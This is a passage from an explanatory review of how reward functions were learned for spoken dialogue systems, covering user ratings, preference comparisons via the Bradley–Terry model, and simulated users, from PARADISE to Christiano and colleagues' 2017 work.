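Larsen applied PARADISE to a Danish telephone banking service, using 105 calls by 35 customers. The fit gave weights of 0.41 to $\kappa$ and 0.47 to speech recognition and explained 51% of the variance, much like the results from AT&T. But he saw no hard evidence that satisfaction rises linearly with performance, and noted that curves for speech recognition sometimes bend abruptly at a threshold. Assuming linearity would be a serious mistake in a reward, because it would give the same credit for raising recognition from 95% to 100% as from 60% to 65%, even if callers notice only one of the two.

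Larsen also objected that PARADISE needs test tasks with clearly defined goals, and said he knew of no published validation of its questionnaire. In Larsen (2003), *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, he extended the second complaint to the whole field, where researchers mostly assembled their satisfaction measures ad hoc. If nobody has checked that the questions measure satisfaction, a regression that predicts the answers may be predicting something other than satisfaction.

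Larsen himself got weights close to AT&T's using a different questionnaire, with 20 statements that researchers in Edinburgh had tested and revised several times. He reasoned that either the regression is insensitive to the choice of questionnaire, or the two questionnaires capture the same attitudes, in which case his results support AT&T's.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič fitted the formula twice for a Slovenian weather service, and the two versions had no predictor in common. In the first experiment, a hidden person both interpreted the callers' speech and decided what to say. In the second, a person still interpreted the speech, but a program made the decisions. Satisfaction in the first experiment depended mainly on how often callers heard that the information was unavailable, with a weight of $-0.69$. In the second, the significant predictors were task success, elapsed time and how often the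 system checked what had gone before. The share of variance explained fell from 58% to 26%, although the researchers had removed about a tenth of the observations as outliers. Changing the dialogue manager, as training a policy also does, was apparently enough to change what predicted satisfaction.

Su and colleagues still cited Larsen's doubts in 2016. They also raised a more practical objection, that a system can seldom determine whether a real user's task is complete, so it cannot compute the formula.

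### What paid callers' ratings were worth

The Cambridge group tried training on the raw ratings. For *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues recruited callers through the paid-task website Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each caller had an assignment, such as finding a pub that allows children and has a television, and getting its address, phone number and postcode. At the end the caller pressed 1 for success or 0 for failure. The reward was the group's usual one, 20 for success minus the number of turns.

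It went well at first. The policy started from random behaviour, and after 680 calls it performed about as well as one trained on a user simulator. The researchers then let it carry on to 2,960 calls, expecting further progress, and performance rose and fell in a slow cycle instead. From about the 1,500th call, the callers' ratings and the actual completion of tasks moved apart. A comparison of three sets of calls showed how little the ratings could be trusted:

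| | Random policy | Policy during training | Simulator-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Tasks fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Rated a success when complete | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Rated a success when incomplete | 26% | 57% | 68% |

A completed call was about three times as likely as an incomplete one to get a 1 with the random policy, but only 1.4 times as likely with the simulator-trained policy. Gašić and colleagues suggested that people easily notice failure when a system behaves irrationally, but find it harder to judge, and lean towards "success", when it behaves sensibly. The ratings thus became less informative as the policy improved, when the remaining mistakes were subtle and accurate feedback mattered most.

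Not all of this was carelessness. Su and colleagues describe a caller who asks for a restaurant's phone number, forgets to ask for the address and reports success. The log counts the task as incomplete, but the caller might reasonably feel that the system had answered every question. The rating and the log measure slightly different things in such cases, and they disagree partly because the task is artificial.

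In simulations, making 30% of the rewards wrong reduced performance far more than errors in the user's input at rates of up to 50%. This makes sense because the POMDP accounted for misheard speech, but the learner treated the rewards as more or less correct.

The group's first remedy was to filter out calls in which the rating didn't match the log. Gašić and colleagues kept 1,362 of 1,952 recorded calls, and a policy trained on these did better in simulation than one trained on all the calls. In 2013 Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, used the same filter during live training. It accepted 1,081 of 1,274 calls, and this time learning was smooth. The policy then succeeded in 96.8% of test calls, against 93.5% for the better of two policies trained on a simulator. The researchers had also introduced a much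 richer description of the dialogue and a better method of exploration, so the filter may not fully explain the smooth learning.

The filter works only when callers have assigned tasks. It also discards calls that callers rated as successes although something was missing, so the learner gets no feedback on calls in which the system did nearly everything right. By the figures in the table, these calls made up about nine in ten disagreements during the 2011 training.

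Other researchers inferred a reward from recorded dialogues that already had scores. Su and colleagues mention that Layla El Asri, Romain Laroche and Olivier Pietquin used such scores to enrich the reward so that a policy would learn faster. These methods don't require questioning live callers, but somebody, often an expert, has to score the recordings reliably first. Su and colleagues considered such scores hard to get in practice.

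### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

Su and colleagues wanted a reward that didn't require assigned tasks, a simulator or expert scores. Their system asked some callers whether they had found all the information they were looking for and learned to predict the answer. It then used the predictions to train its policy on the remaining calls. The policy and the reward model both started untrained and learned together, one call at a time.

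Calls vary in length, so a recurrent neural network first compressed each one into 64 numbers. The researchers had trained this network on 8,565 earlier calls to reconstruct a dialogue from its compressed version, which required no ratings. The reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a new case from similar past cases and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Its measure of similarity between two compressed calls $d$ and $d'$ was

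$$k(d, d') = p^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d - d' \rVert^2}{2l^2}\right) + \sigma_n^2$$

The exponential is largest when the two calls are alike, so a rating most influences predictions for calls that resemble the rated one. The length $l$ sets how quickly that influence fades, and $p$ sets how far predictions can range. The last term, $\sigma_n^2$, allows for noise in the ratings, so when two nearly identical calls get opposite ratings, the model can treat one as a careless answer and follow the majority instead of having to fit both. The researchers estimated the noise level from the ratings, along with $p$ and $l$.

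For each finished call the model produces an estimate $\mu$, which is positive if success looks likely, and a variance $\sigma^2$ for its uncertainty. The probability of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose $\mu$ is 1.5. If the model has seen many similar calls and $\sigma^2$ is 0.2, the probability is 91%. If the call is unlike anything before and $\sigma^2$ is 3, the same estimate gives only 77%. The system asked the caller whenever the probability lay between 15% and 85%, so it would ask in the second case and not in the first. (It began by asking everyone and narrowed the range over the first 50 calls.) When it asked, the answer set the reward and joined the model's data. Otherwise the prediction set the reward.

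Su and colleagues compared this method with three other rewards: the raw rating, the agreement filter, and a neural network trained on 1,000 simulated calls to recognise success. They used paid callers and trained three policies with each method. Between the 400th and 500th calls, callers judged 91.7% of calls successful with the new method, 90.7% with the raw rating and 89.0% with the network, differences too small to mean much. The rate with the agreement filter was 85.0%, and it took about 700 calls to collect 500 usable ones.

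The researchers continued training with the two leading methods. Between calls 500 and 850, success averaged 90.9% with the learned reward and 87.1% with raw ratings, a significant difference. They attributed it to the noise term, which is plausible given the trouble that raw ratings had caused in 2011. However, the margins of error were calculated as if the calls were independent, and with only three training runs per method, chance differences between runs could explain some of the gap. It is clearer that the learned reward needed fewer answers from users. Each run of 850 calls used about 150, whereas training on raw ratings used an answer from every caller.

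The model was much worse at recognising failure. Across the three runs, its predictions determined the reward for 2,096 calls. The experimenters also had the callers' ratings of these calls, but used them only to check the model. Callers had reported 204 failures, and the model identified 52% of them. For the other 98 or so, the policy received the full 20 points for a success. Overall accuracy was still about 95%, but a model that always predicted success would have scored 90%.

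Su and colleagues blamed the policy's constant improvement, which left few failed calls to learn from. The compressed calls suggest a further cause, because only the long failed calls clustered together. Other failures were scattered among the successes, where a method based on similarity would be expected to miss them. The rule for asking questions made such errors hard to correct. When the model was confidently wrong about a kind of call, the system did not ask about it and so never received the answer that would have corrected the model. Some of the 98 may have been good calls that callers had marked down by mistake, which the noise term was meant to correct for.

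A more basic limit is that the noise term handles inconsistent ratings but not consistently lenient ones. If most callers report success when the postcode is missing, the model learns to count those calls as successes. The 2011 results suggest that leniency was the more common problem. The comparison could not have revealed it, because the success rates came from the callers' ratings. Su, Gašić and Young (2018) later extended the method to compression networks trained with labels as well as without them, which might help with the failures that looked like successes but not with lenient callers.

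Reward models for language models mostly handle uncertainty more crudely. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless labellers by assuming a fixed 10% chance that a person answered at random. The standard reward model, as Lambert described it in 2025, attaches no variance to its scores. Disagreement among labellers does keep the scores of two answers close together. If 73% of people prefer one answer, the best-fitting gap is about 1, however many people judge the pair. But the model may give the same gap to a pair of answers unlike any that people have judged, and its output doesn't show whether the gap reflects disagreement among people or a guess by the model.

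## Comparing two interactions instead of scoring one

Dialogue researchers fitted rewards to users' ratings of single calls, such as a survey total or a 1 or 0 entered on a telephone keypad. A preference comparison is a judgement that one output or interaction is better than another, without a score for either. For example, someone who has tried two versions of a restaurant guide need only say which was better. Developers of language models rely heavily on these comparisons, on the grounds that people compare more reliably than they score. This common assumption is probably true in some settings, but the evidence for it is patchy.

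### The case against ratings

Georgios Yannakakis and Héctor Martínez, who study computer games and emotion, set out the argument in *Ratings are Overrated!* (2015). The argument's premises don't all support the same conclusion.

People use rating scales differently. Two people who find a device equally easy to use may tick "very easy" and "extremely easy", so an average of their answers mixes up differences between devices with differences between people. If each person instead says which of two devices is easier to use, the way they use a rating scale no longer affects the result.

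A person's use of the scale can also shift during a session. For example, ratings may gradually rise, so that whatever comes last gets the best one. Comparisons might have the same bias, but only an experiment can show whether they do.

The points on a scale have an order but no known spacing. The step from "fairly" to "extremely" may be bigger than the step from "moderately" to "fairly". If so, the average of the numbers assigned to those words has no clear meaning. This is a problem with averaging, and researchers can avoid it without asking anyone to make comparisons. *Ratings are Overrated!* itself recommends turning existing ratings into orderings, as long as each ordering uses only one person's ratings.

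Ratings can carry information beyond their order, so the last premise, that a comparison loses nothing, goes too far. *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* proves that suitable estimators based on ratings beat every estimator that uses only the rankings, however badly calibrated the raters are. But the proof assumes that each rater's numbers agree with that rater's own ranking, and a scale that shifts during a session can break that assumption.

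*Rating vs. Preference* (Yannakakis and Hallam, 2011) looked for such shifts by having the same people rate and compare. Seventy-six children played pairs of 90-second versions of a physical game called Bug-Smasher, with each pair played in both orders. They rated how fun each version was out of 10 and said which of the two was more fun. Ratings and comparisons mostly agreed. (The reported correlation of 0.857 implies a mismatch in about 7% of clear cases, although the paper's text gives 16.6%.) However, the ratings significantly favoured whichever version came second, and the comparisons did not. When the order changed, 48% of the ratings favoured the same position instead of the same version, compared with 34% of the comparisons.

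A second study, in which 36 adults played a screen game, gave less clear results. The adults reported seven feelings, including fun, frustration and anxiety. Playing order significantly affected the ratings of four feelings and the comparisons of none. Across all seven, though, neither method showed a significant order effect, and the comparisons followed playing order slightly more often than the ratings did (35% against 31%). Comparing seems to reduce one kind of bias, but the children still contradicted themselves about a third of the time when they compared.

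In affective computing, the argument became one about emotion itself. *The ordinal nature of emotions* (2017) treats emotions as intrinsically relative, so annotators should record order rather than level. Yannakakis and Martínez (2015), in *Grounding Truth via Ordinal Annotation*, had already tried this on five videos with four annotators, all researchers trained in the subject. In one condition, the annotators continuously moved a dot to show how active and how pleasant a person's emotion was. In the other, they clicked only when they saw a change and picked one of eight directions. They agreed more in the second condition, but it also gave them far fewer options and let them record nothing when little was happening, either of which could raise agreement. According to *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations* (2025), most continuous annotation of emotion still relies on absolute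 ratings.

### From choices back to scores

A policy needs a number to maximise, so somebody has to turn the comparisons back into scores. The usual tool is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(B) - r(A)\big)}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two options. If the long answer about sleep scores 2 and the short one scores 1, the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about a 73% chance that a person prefers the long answer. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

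To fit the scores, a program starts with guesses and adjusts them to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each choice is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave that choice. The loss is 0.31 when someone picks the long answer and 1.31 when someone picks the short one. Each pick of the short answer pushes the two scores closer together.

The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If A scores one point above B, and B one point above C, people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. This means people need to make far fewer comparisons, but it assumes that all the options can be ranked on a single scale. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit these preferences.

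A comparison doesn't record how strongly a person prefers the winner, so the formula bases the difference between two scores on how often people agree. If 99 people in 100 prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the best-fitting difference is 4.6. If people split 60 to 40 over whether a medical answer is too blunt, the difference is 0.4, even if everyone cares far more about bluntness than about spelling. A policy trained on these scores would give priority to spelling.

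Comparisons also don't show whether either option is any good. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a terrible answer can win if the other is worse. The adults in the study by Yannakakis and Hallam could say that both games had produced a feeling equally or that neither had, but most comparison data for reward models have no equivalent of "neither".

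### Pairs of dialogues that nobody compared

An early attempt to learn a reward from preferences in spoken dialogue came from NTT, the Japanese telephone company. In *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) wanted a system that would listen attentively while people talked about their lives. Such a conversation has no task to complete, so there is no obvious event to reward.

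The researchers calculated the preferences from ratings, according to the abstract and the fuller account in Sugiyama's (2016) thesis, *Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora*. Ten listeners and 37 speakers held 1,259 conversations. Two annotators who had not taken part then rated each conversation from 1 to 7 according to how far they would have felt "heard" in the speaker's place. If an annotator gave one conversation a 6 and another a 3, the program recorded a preference for the first. Su and colleagues described the study as one in which users ranked pairs of dialogues, but the ratings did not come from the users, and nobody was asked to compare two dialogues.

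The researchers discarded the numerical scores because some raters are harsher than others. *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), a Japanese version of the paper, gives the example of two annotators who have the same opinion of a conversation but score it 3 and 6. The researchers also kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, since a smaller difference could easily have been reversed. In one experiment, the training set held 500 conversations and 200 randomly generated sequences, which the researchers had added for variety and given the lowest rating. This set yielded 149,515 pairs, though they contained no information that was not already in the ratings.

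Sugiyama and colleagues adapted inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the recorded behaviour would be a good choice. The standard version treats every recording as equally good, so researchers have to discard the mediocre ones first. They wanted to learn from the mediocre ones too. They reduced each sentence to one of 32 types, such as a greeting, a question about a habit or an expression of sympathy. The type of the speaker's latest sentence was the state, and the listener's reply was the action. The unknown reward $\theta$ assigned a value to each move from one speaker state to the next, so it might give a high value to a question that led the speaker to disclose a preference.

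From a trial version of $\theta$, the program worked out the value $Q_\theta(s,a)$ of each reply by looking two steps ahead. It added these values up to get a predicted rating for the whole conversation:

$$e_i = \sum_t Q_\theta(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t})$$

It then checked every pair. If the annotator had rated conversation $i$ above conversation $j$ but the prediction reversed them, it changed $\theta$ to raise $e_i$ relative to $e_j$. It repeated the process until the ordering stopped improving. Unlike the Bradley–Terry formula, this objective depends only on whether each pair is in the right order.

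Sugiyama compared the method with two others. One used the ratings directly as numerical rewards, and the other applied standard inverse reinforcement learning to conversations rated 4 or higher. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with human ratings. The first column gives results for methods trained on one annotator's ratings and tested on the other's. The second column covers only conversations that the two annotators rated within one point of each other.

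| Source of predictions | All conversations | Annotators within a point |
|---|---|---|
| Order of ratings | 0.200 | 0.363 |
| Ratings as numbers | 0.069 | 0.218 |
| Well-rated conversations only | −0.001 | 0.285 |
| The other annotator | 0.211 | 0.817 |

Using the order clearly helped. On all conversations, the method predicted one annotator's ratings almost as well as the other annotator did, and Sugiyama took this as a sign that it could stand in for a human judge. That seems too generous, because the annotators put pairs in the same order only 63% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. On conversations where the annotators agreed, the method did far worse than they did, although selecting for agreement was bound to make the human figure high.

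All the tests used recorded conversations, so nobody talked to a system trained on the reward. Four years later, the thesis still listed a live test as future work. The reward also depended only on the type of sentence, not on what anyone had said, so a sympathetic reply to the wrong story would have received the highest score.

### Preferences in place of numbers for robots and patients

Researchers outside dialogue systems had a different complaint, that numerical rewards can be arbitrary. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) cited a study of medical treatment that had set the reward for a patient's death at −60. This largely arbitrary figure determines how much risk of death the policy will accept in exchange for a smaller tumour.

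Cheng and colleagues proposed learning which of two actions is better in a given state. Their program tries each action in a simulator, follows the current policy from there, and compares the results. From many such comparisons it learns to rank all the actions available in any state. An older method that used the same simulations learned from a state only if one action was clearly the best. For example, if two treatments worked equally well and a third was clearly worse, the older method discarded all three results, whereas the new one could still learn to avoid the third. The new method could also leave two actions unranked when each was better on a different criterion, which a single numerical reward does not allow.

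Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, compared whole demonstrations. They had swarms of robots in mind, where an expert can neither write a reward for each robot nor show it what to do, but can watch the swarm and say whether it is doing better than before. The method repeats three steps:

1. The agent demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert says whether the demonstration is better than the best one so far.
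3. The agent updates its model of the expert's preferences and uses it to choose the next policy to demonstrate.

The model describes a demonstration by the share of time the agent spends in each situation, which the program identifies from the agent's sensor and motor readings. Each situation has a weight, and the weighted sum of the shares is the demonstration's estimated value. If a robot spends 70% of its time moving freely (weight 1) and 30% pushing against a wall (weight −2), the value is 0.1.

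After a few answers, many sets of weights still fit, and Akrour and colleagues used this uncertainty to decide what to show next. For a candidate demonstration $u$ and the best one so far, $u^*$, they wanted the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\max(\langle w, u\rangle, \langle w, u^*\rangle)\big]$$

where $\langle w, u\rangle$ is the weighted sum and the average runs over all the weights that fit. The maximum is there because the expert will keep whichever demonstration is better. Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible and the current best scores 3 under both. A safe candidate that scores 3.5 under both is worth 3.5. A risky one that scores 5 under one set and 0 under the other is worth $(5 + 3)/2 = 4$, so the agent demonstrates the risky one. (The exact calculation was too slow, and APRIL used an approximation.)

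On two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car out of a valley and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient, APRIL needed about 15 demonstrations to match inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with an expert's demonstration. The expert answers only "better" or "not better" each time, so this is about 15 bits of information. But the expert in these experiments was a short program. In the cancer problem it chose whichever treatment ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity, and it answered consistently however many comparisons it made. Akrour and colleagues noted that a real expert might dislike a demonstration because of one fragment, and suggested that future work learn from preferences between fragments.

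Artem Sokolov, Stefan Riezler and colleagues applied comparisons to machine translation. Their 2015 system learned from a score for one translation at a time. In 2016 they added a version that produced two candidate translations and learned from feedback on which was better. This sped up learning in their simulations. A program again gave the feedback, by checking the candidates against reference translations.

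None of these policy-learning experiments involved a person comparing two outputs. Yannakakis and Hallam had comparisons from real players, but they were studying questionnaires, not training a policy.

### What the 2017 paper added

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as APRIL and a 2014 successor by the same group. They replaced nearly every component so that the approach would work on much harder problems with real people making the comparisons.

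The reward model became a neural network. The earlier work had assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of a few features, which was workable for robots with four moving parts. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with dozens, and Atari players that saw only the screen. Their network gave a reward $r(o_t, a_t)$ for each moment, based on what the agent observed and did, and they put the sum over a clip into the Bradley–Terry formula:

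$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\sum_t r(o_t^2, a_t^2) - \sum_t r(o_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}$$

The network can learn which moments made a clip better by finding one set of momentary rewards that explains hundreds of answers about different clips. A single answer isn't enough to identify those moments.

They also showed people short clips instead of whole demonstrations, as Akrour and colleagues had suggested. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer a typical question. In trials, longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and with very short clips people spent most of their time working out what was happening. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest length at which judging time rose in proportion to clip length. They estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, using less than ten times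 as much human time.

The third change was that the agent no longer had to wait for people's answers. With APRIL, the agent has to wait for an answer after every demonstration. In the 2017 system, the policy practised, people compared clips and the reward model learned from their answers, all at the same time. Questions became less frequent but continued throughout training. The later questions mattered because, when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the early clips taught one agent's reward model only part of what made play good in the video game Pong. That agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

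With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well on most tasks as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 and the results were more mixed. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The most striking result needed no existing reward at all. After 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a one-legged robot could do repeated backflips, which would be very hard to specify in a formula. (The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and each result with human feedback on the standard tasks came from a single run.)

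The paper is weaker evidence on whether people compare better than they score. Christiano and colleagues said that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but reported no measurements of this. Their experiment comparing the two formats replaced people with a program that knew the true reward and answered perfectly in either format. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, and neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. They thought this was because the robots' rewards varied so much in size that a network struggled to predict them. Since no people gave the answers, the experiment shows only that comparisons can be easier for a network to learn from.

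### Why comparisons had looked too expensive

Su and colleagues accepted in 2016 that people are better at relative judgements, but rejected comparisons because ranking pairs of dialogues was costly and would not scale. This misdescribed what Sugiyama and colleagues had done, though it was a reasonable judgement about telephone calls. The Cambridge system could ask a caller one question at the end of a call that had to happen anyway. A comparison would have required the same person to call twice about the same restaurant, already knowing the answer the second time, or a stranger to listen to two recordings. Sugiyama and colleagues had raised the same objection to other people's methods as a reason for using ratings that each annotator had to supply only once.

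A year later Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each. The computing for the same experiment cost about $25, so human judgement no longer dominated the budget, and they saw little point in reducing its cost much further. The price fell mainly because each judgement covered only a second or two of behaviour, and anyone could make it after reading a sentence or two of instructions.

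Short excerpts of a telephone call are hard to compare, because two seconds of a conversation about restaurants may contain only half a question, and whether the call succeeds depends on what the caller wanted. Language models made comparison easier in another way. A model can answer the same question many times, and a reader can judge the answers side by side, whereas no caller can be expected to keep repeating a question. Ranking saves more effort still. When a labeller for InstructGPT ranked four answers, the ranking contained six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contained 36. But these are comparisons of single replies. Two complete conversations take as long to read as they did in 2016, and the reader still has to guess what the user wanted from them.

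## Practising on simulated users

Dialogue researchers seldom had the resources to have people compare whole conversations, and a POMDP system needed far more training conversations than real callers could supply. Most groups therefore wrote a program to simulate the caller. *User Simulation for Spoken Dialog System Development* (Ai, 2009) describes how such a program can produce conversations for a policy to learn from and replace people when designers test the result.

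A user simulator predicts what a user will do next, such as naming a town, repeating an answer or hanging up, while a reward model predicts how much the user will value what the system did. Training needs both, and accuracy in one doesn't make up for errors in the other. If the simulated caller readily answers four questions at once, the policy learns to ask four at once, however accurate the reward is. In most of this work the designers kept the usual hand-written reward and put their effort into the simulator.

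### Too few recordings

NJFun could learn from real calls because its designers had reduced a conversation to 62 states. Later systems kept far more detail. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) mentions one with about $10^{87}$ possible states. A typical collection at the time held about a thousand annotated dialogues, so almost every state was missing from the data, and the counting that had worked for NJFun was impossible.

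Even a larger set of recordings would have contained only the moves that the recorded systems made. Researchers also had to choose the states and actions before they annotated the dialogues, and changing that choice afterwards took a lot of work.

The alternative is to fit a simulator to the recordings, so that it responds to each system move roughly as people did, and then train the policy in conversation with the simulator for as long as necessary. This makes better use of the same data because the simulator only has to learn how people answer, say, a request for a date, and can then use that answer in any conversation where the system asks for one. But it assumes that people would answer in the same way in conversations that no recorded system held.

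Most simulators exchanged dialogue acts, which are short codes for what an utterance does, rather than speech or text. For example, "I want to go to London" is coded as providing information, with the destination as the subject and London as the value.

### From the bigram user to the agenda

Wieland Eckert, Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini proposed the first statistical simulator of this kind in 1997. It was a bigram model, which means that it looked only at the system's last move $a_s$ and chose the user's reply $a_u$ according to how often the two had occurred together:

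$$P(a_u \mid a_s) = \frac{\text{count}(a_s, a_u)}{\text{count}(a_s)}$$

The model is easy to fit and works for any subject, but it doesn't keep track of earlier replies. In an example from Schatzmann and colleagues' survey, the system asks where the user is flying from, and the simulated user answers New York. The system then asks where the user wants to go, and the answer is "I'm going to New York." Either reply would be fine alone, but together they are inconsistent. Such conversations can go on for a long time as the simulated user repeats itself and changes its answers.

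Levin's group then restricted the model to sensible pairs of system and user moves. For a question about the destination, the restricted model uses the probability that the user answers it and the probabilities that the user volunteers one, two or more other facts. These probabilities describe how cooperative the simulated user is and how much initiative it takes. Replies now suited the question, but each still depended only on the system's last move, so the simulated user could request a flight from New York to New York.

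Konrad Scheffler and Steve Young gave the simulated user an explicit goal, a table of facts that stayed fixed throughout the conversation. They mapped every path the user might take as a network of choices. In their cinema example, the user mumbles something incomprehensible at random, but its goal determines whether it asks for a list of films or for the times of one film. This made the user consistent, but the network had to be mapped by hand for every new subject.

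Olivier Pietquin combined the two approaches in 2004. He kept Levin's short list of probabilities but made each one depend on the user's goal and on a simple memory of what the user had already said:

$$P(\text{give destination} \mid \text{asked for destination}, \text{goal}, \text{memory})$$

A user who has already given the destination three times can therefore behave differently from one who hasn't given it yet. Pietquin set the probabilities by hand, using common sense. He also wanted to represent the user's satisfaction, although accounts differ on whether this was part of the model or a plan for later. In a simulator, unlike in a reward, satisfaction helps to predict behaviour, such as when an irritated caller will give up.

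*The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* (Schatzmann and Young, 2009) gives the fullest description of the agenda-based simulator, which turns the user's goal into a stack of things to say. Suppose the user wants a central bar that serves beer, and needs its name, address and phone number. The simulator starts by stacking one act for each requirement and one for each question, with a goodbye at the bottom. At each turn it takes one or more acts off the top and says them. The dialogue system's replies can add new acts to the top. If the system asks whether the user wants wine, the simulator adds a correction, which it says before the remaining questions.

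The stack helps early in training, when the policy is still making random moves, because an agenda user can continue through its agenda while a bigram user can only respond to those moves. Recordings do not show a caller's mental agenda, so Schatzmann and Young estimated the model's probabilities indirectly. Their program worked out which agendas could have produced the recorded utterances, adjusted the probabilities to make those utterances more likely, and repeated the two steps.

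None of these simulators came very close to predicting individual people. According to the 2006 survey, the better ones of the time scored about 35% when researchers compared their replies with those of real users in the same situations, and the bigram model scored 20%. (The comparison is harsh, since a reply can be perfectly reasonable without being the one that a particular caller gave.)

### Changing the simulator after training

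By 2005 several groups had reported that policies trained on a simulated user beat hand-written ones, but they had usually tested the trained policies on the same simulated user. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues investigated how such policies would perform with a different simulated user.

They fitted three simulators (the bigram model, Levin's constrained model and Pietquin's) to 697 real conversations in which 97 people had booked flights, hotels and cars through four hand-written systems. The system being trained had to book a flight by finding out two cities, a date and a time. Each of these four facts could be unknown, known or confirmed, which gives $3^4 = 81$ states. The system could ask about or confirm several facts in one turn, so it had 256 possible actions, including hanging up. Its reward was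 20 points for getting all four facts confirmed, minus one point for each action it took.

The policies learned by Q-learning, which needs no estimated MDP of the kind that NJFun used. It corrects its estimate of an action's value after each move:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience can shift the estimate. Suppose an action's estimated value is 5, taking it loses 1 point, and the best action in the next state is worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value calculated from this experience is $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate rises from 5 to 5.3. Learning in such small steps requires many conversations, and each policy had 100,000 training cycles with its simulator.

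For the tests, Schatzmann and colleagues awarded 25 points for each fact obtained and another 25 for each fact confirmed, again minus a point per action. The policy trained on the bigram user averaged 129.9 with that user but 62.9 with Pietquin's user. The best of the four hand-written systems had averaged 108.2, so the first result was a clear success for learning by the usual standard of the time.

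The cause was that in many states the policy repeated a fact back to the user without asking anything, as if saying "So, to London" and waiting. This worked only with the bigram user. In the recordings, systems usually combined such a remark with a question, and people answered the question. The bigram model learned that such a remark tends to get a reply, but not that the reply depended on the question. Pietquin's user mostly stayed silent if the fact was correct, so the policy tried again, sometimes for several turns, and lost a point each time.

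Policies trained on Levin's or Pietquin's user, by contrast, still did well with the bigram user. Schatzmann and colleagues took this as a promising sign that what a policy learns from a good simulator carries over to others. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because all three policies did about equally well with the bigram user, so testing with it reveals little about how good a policy is.

They concluded that training and testing on the same simulator was open to serious doubt. Their results also show that testing on a different simulator can miss problems. All three policies opened by asking for both cities, the date and the time at once. On average they requested over 90% of the unknown facts in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-written systems. Real callers would probably have given muddled answers or hung up, but none of the three simulators allowed for that, so testing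 on a different one could not reveal the problem. This also made the comparison with the hand-written systems uneven, because those systems had been scored with real people.

Schatzmann and colleagues therefore tried a check that used no simulator. They went back to the recordings and tested whether conversations were better when the old systems had behaved more like the learned policy. The correlation was 0.28 for the policy trained on Pietquin's user, and for the bigram policy it was 0.16, which was not significant. The ranking is sensible, but this kind of check is little use for judging moves that none of the old systems made, such as asking four questions at once.

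### An objection from industry

Tim Paek of Microsoft Research wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Paek, 2006) that testing a system on the simulator used to train it is "essentially cheating". He also thought that many comparisons with hand-written systems were unfair, because nobody had tuned the hand-written systems to the reward used to score them. Even better results in a fair simulated comparison did not guarantee that real users would "reward" the system in the same way. Researchers set the reward by intuition, and a caller who suddenly became frustrated might need something quite different from what the reward encouraged.

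Paek's main objection, which would apply even with a perfect simulator, was that learned policies give developers less control. Customers of companies that build telephone systems complain about particular moments in particular calls. In a hand-written system, the developer finds the rule responsible and changes it. A learned policy has no such rule, so changing one action several turns into a call may mean altering the reward, the states or the discount factor and training again, with effects elsewhere that are hard to foresee. Paek expected developers to give up that control only if learned policies always beat their own, in every kind of application. He still considered reinforcement learning the best hope of automating the design of dialogue managers, and suggested that developers could use a learned policy as a first draft.

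To answer the complaint about unfair comparisons, Schatzmann and Young carefully tuned a hand-written policy to the same reward as the learned ones. This greatly reduced the advantage of learning. On a simulator with hand-written rules and no recognition errors, four learned policies matched the hand-written policy but did not beat it. On a second simulator, fitted to data, the hand-written policy did better than the two policies trained on the first simulator.

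### How realistic a practice partner should be

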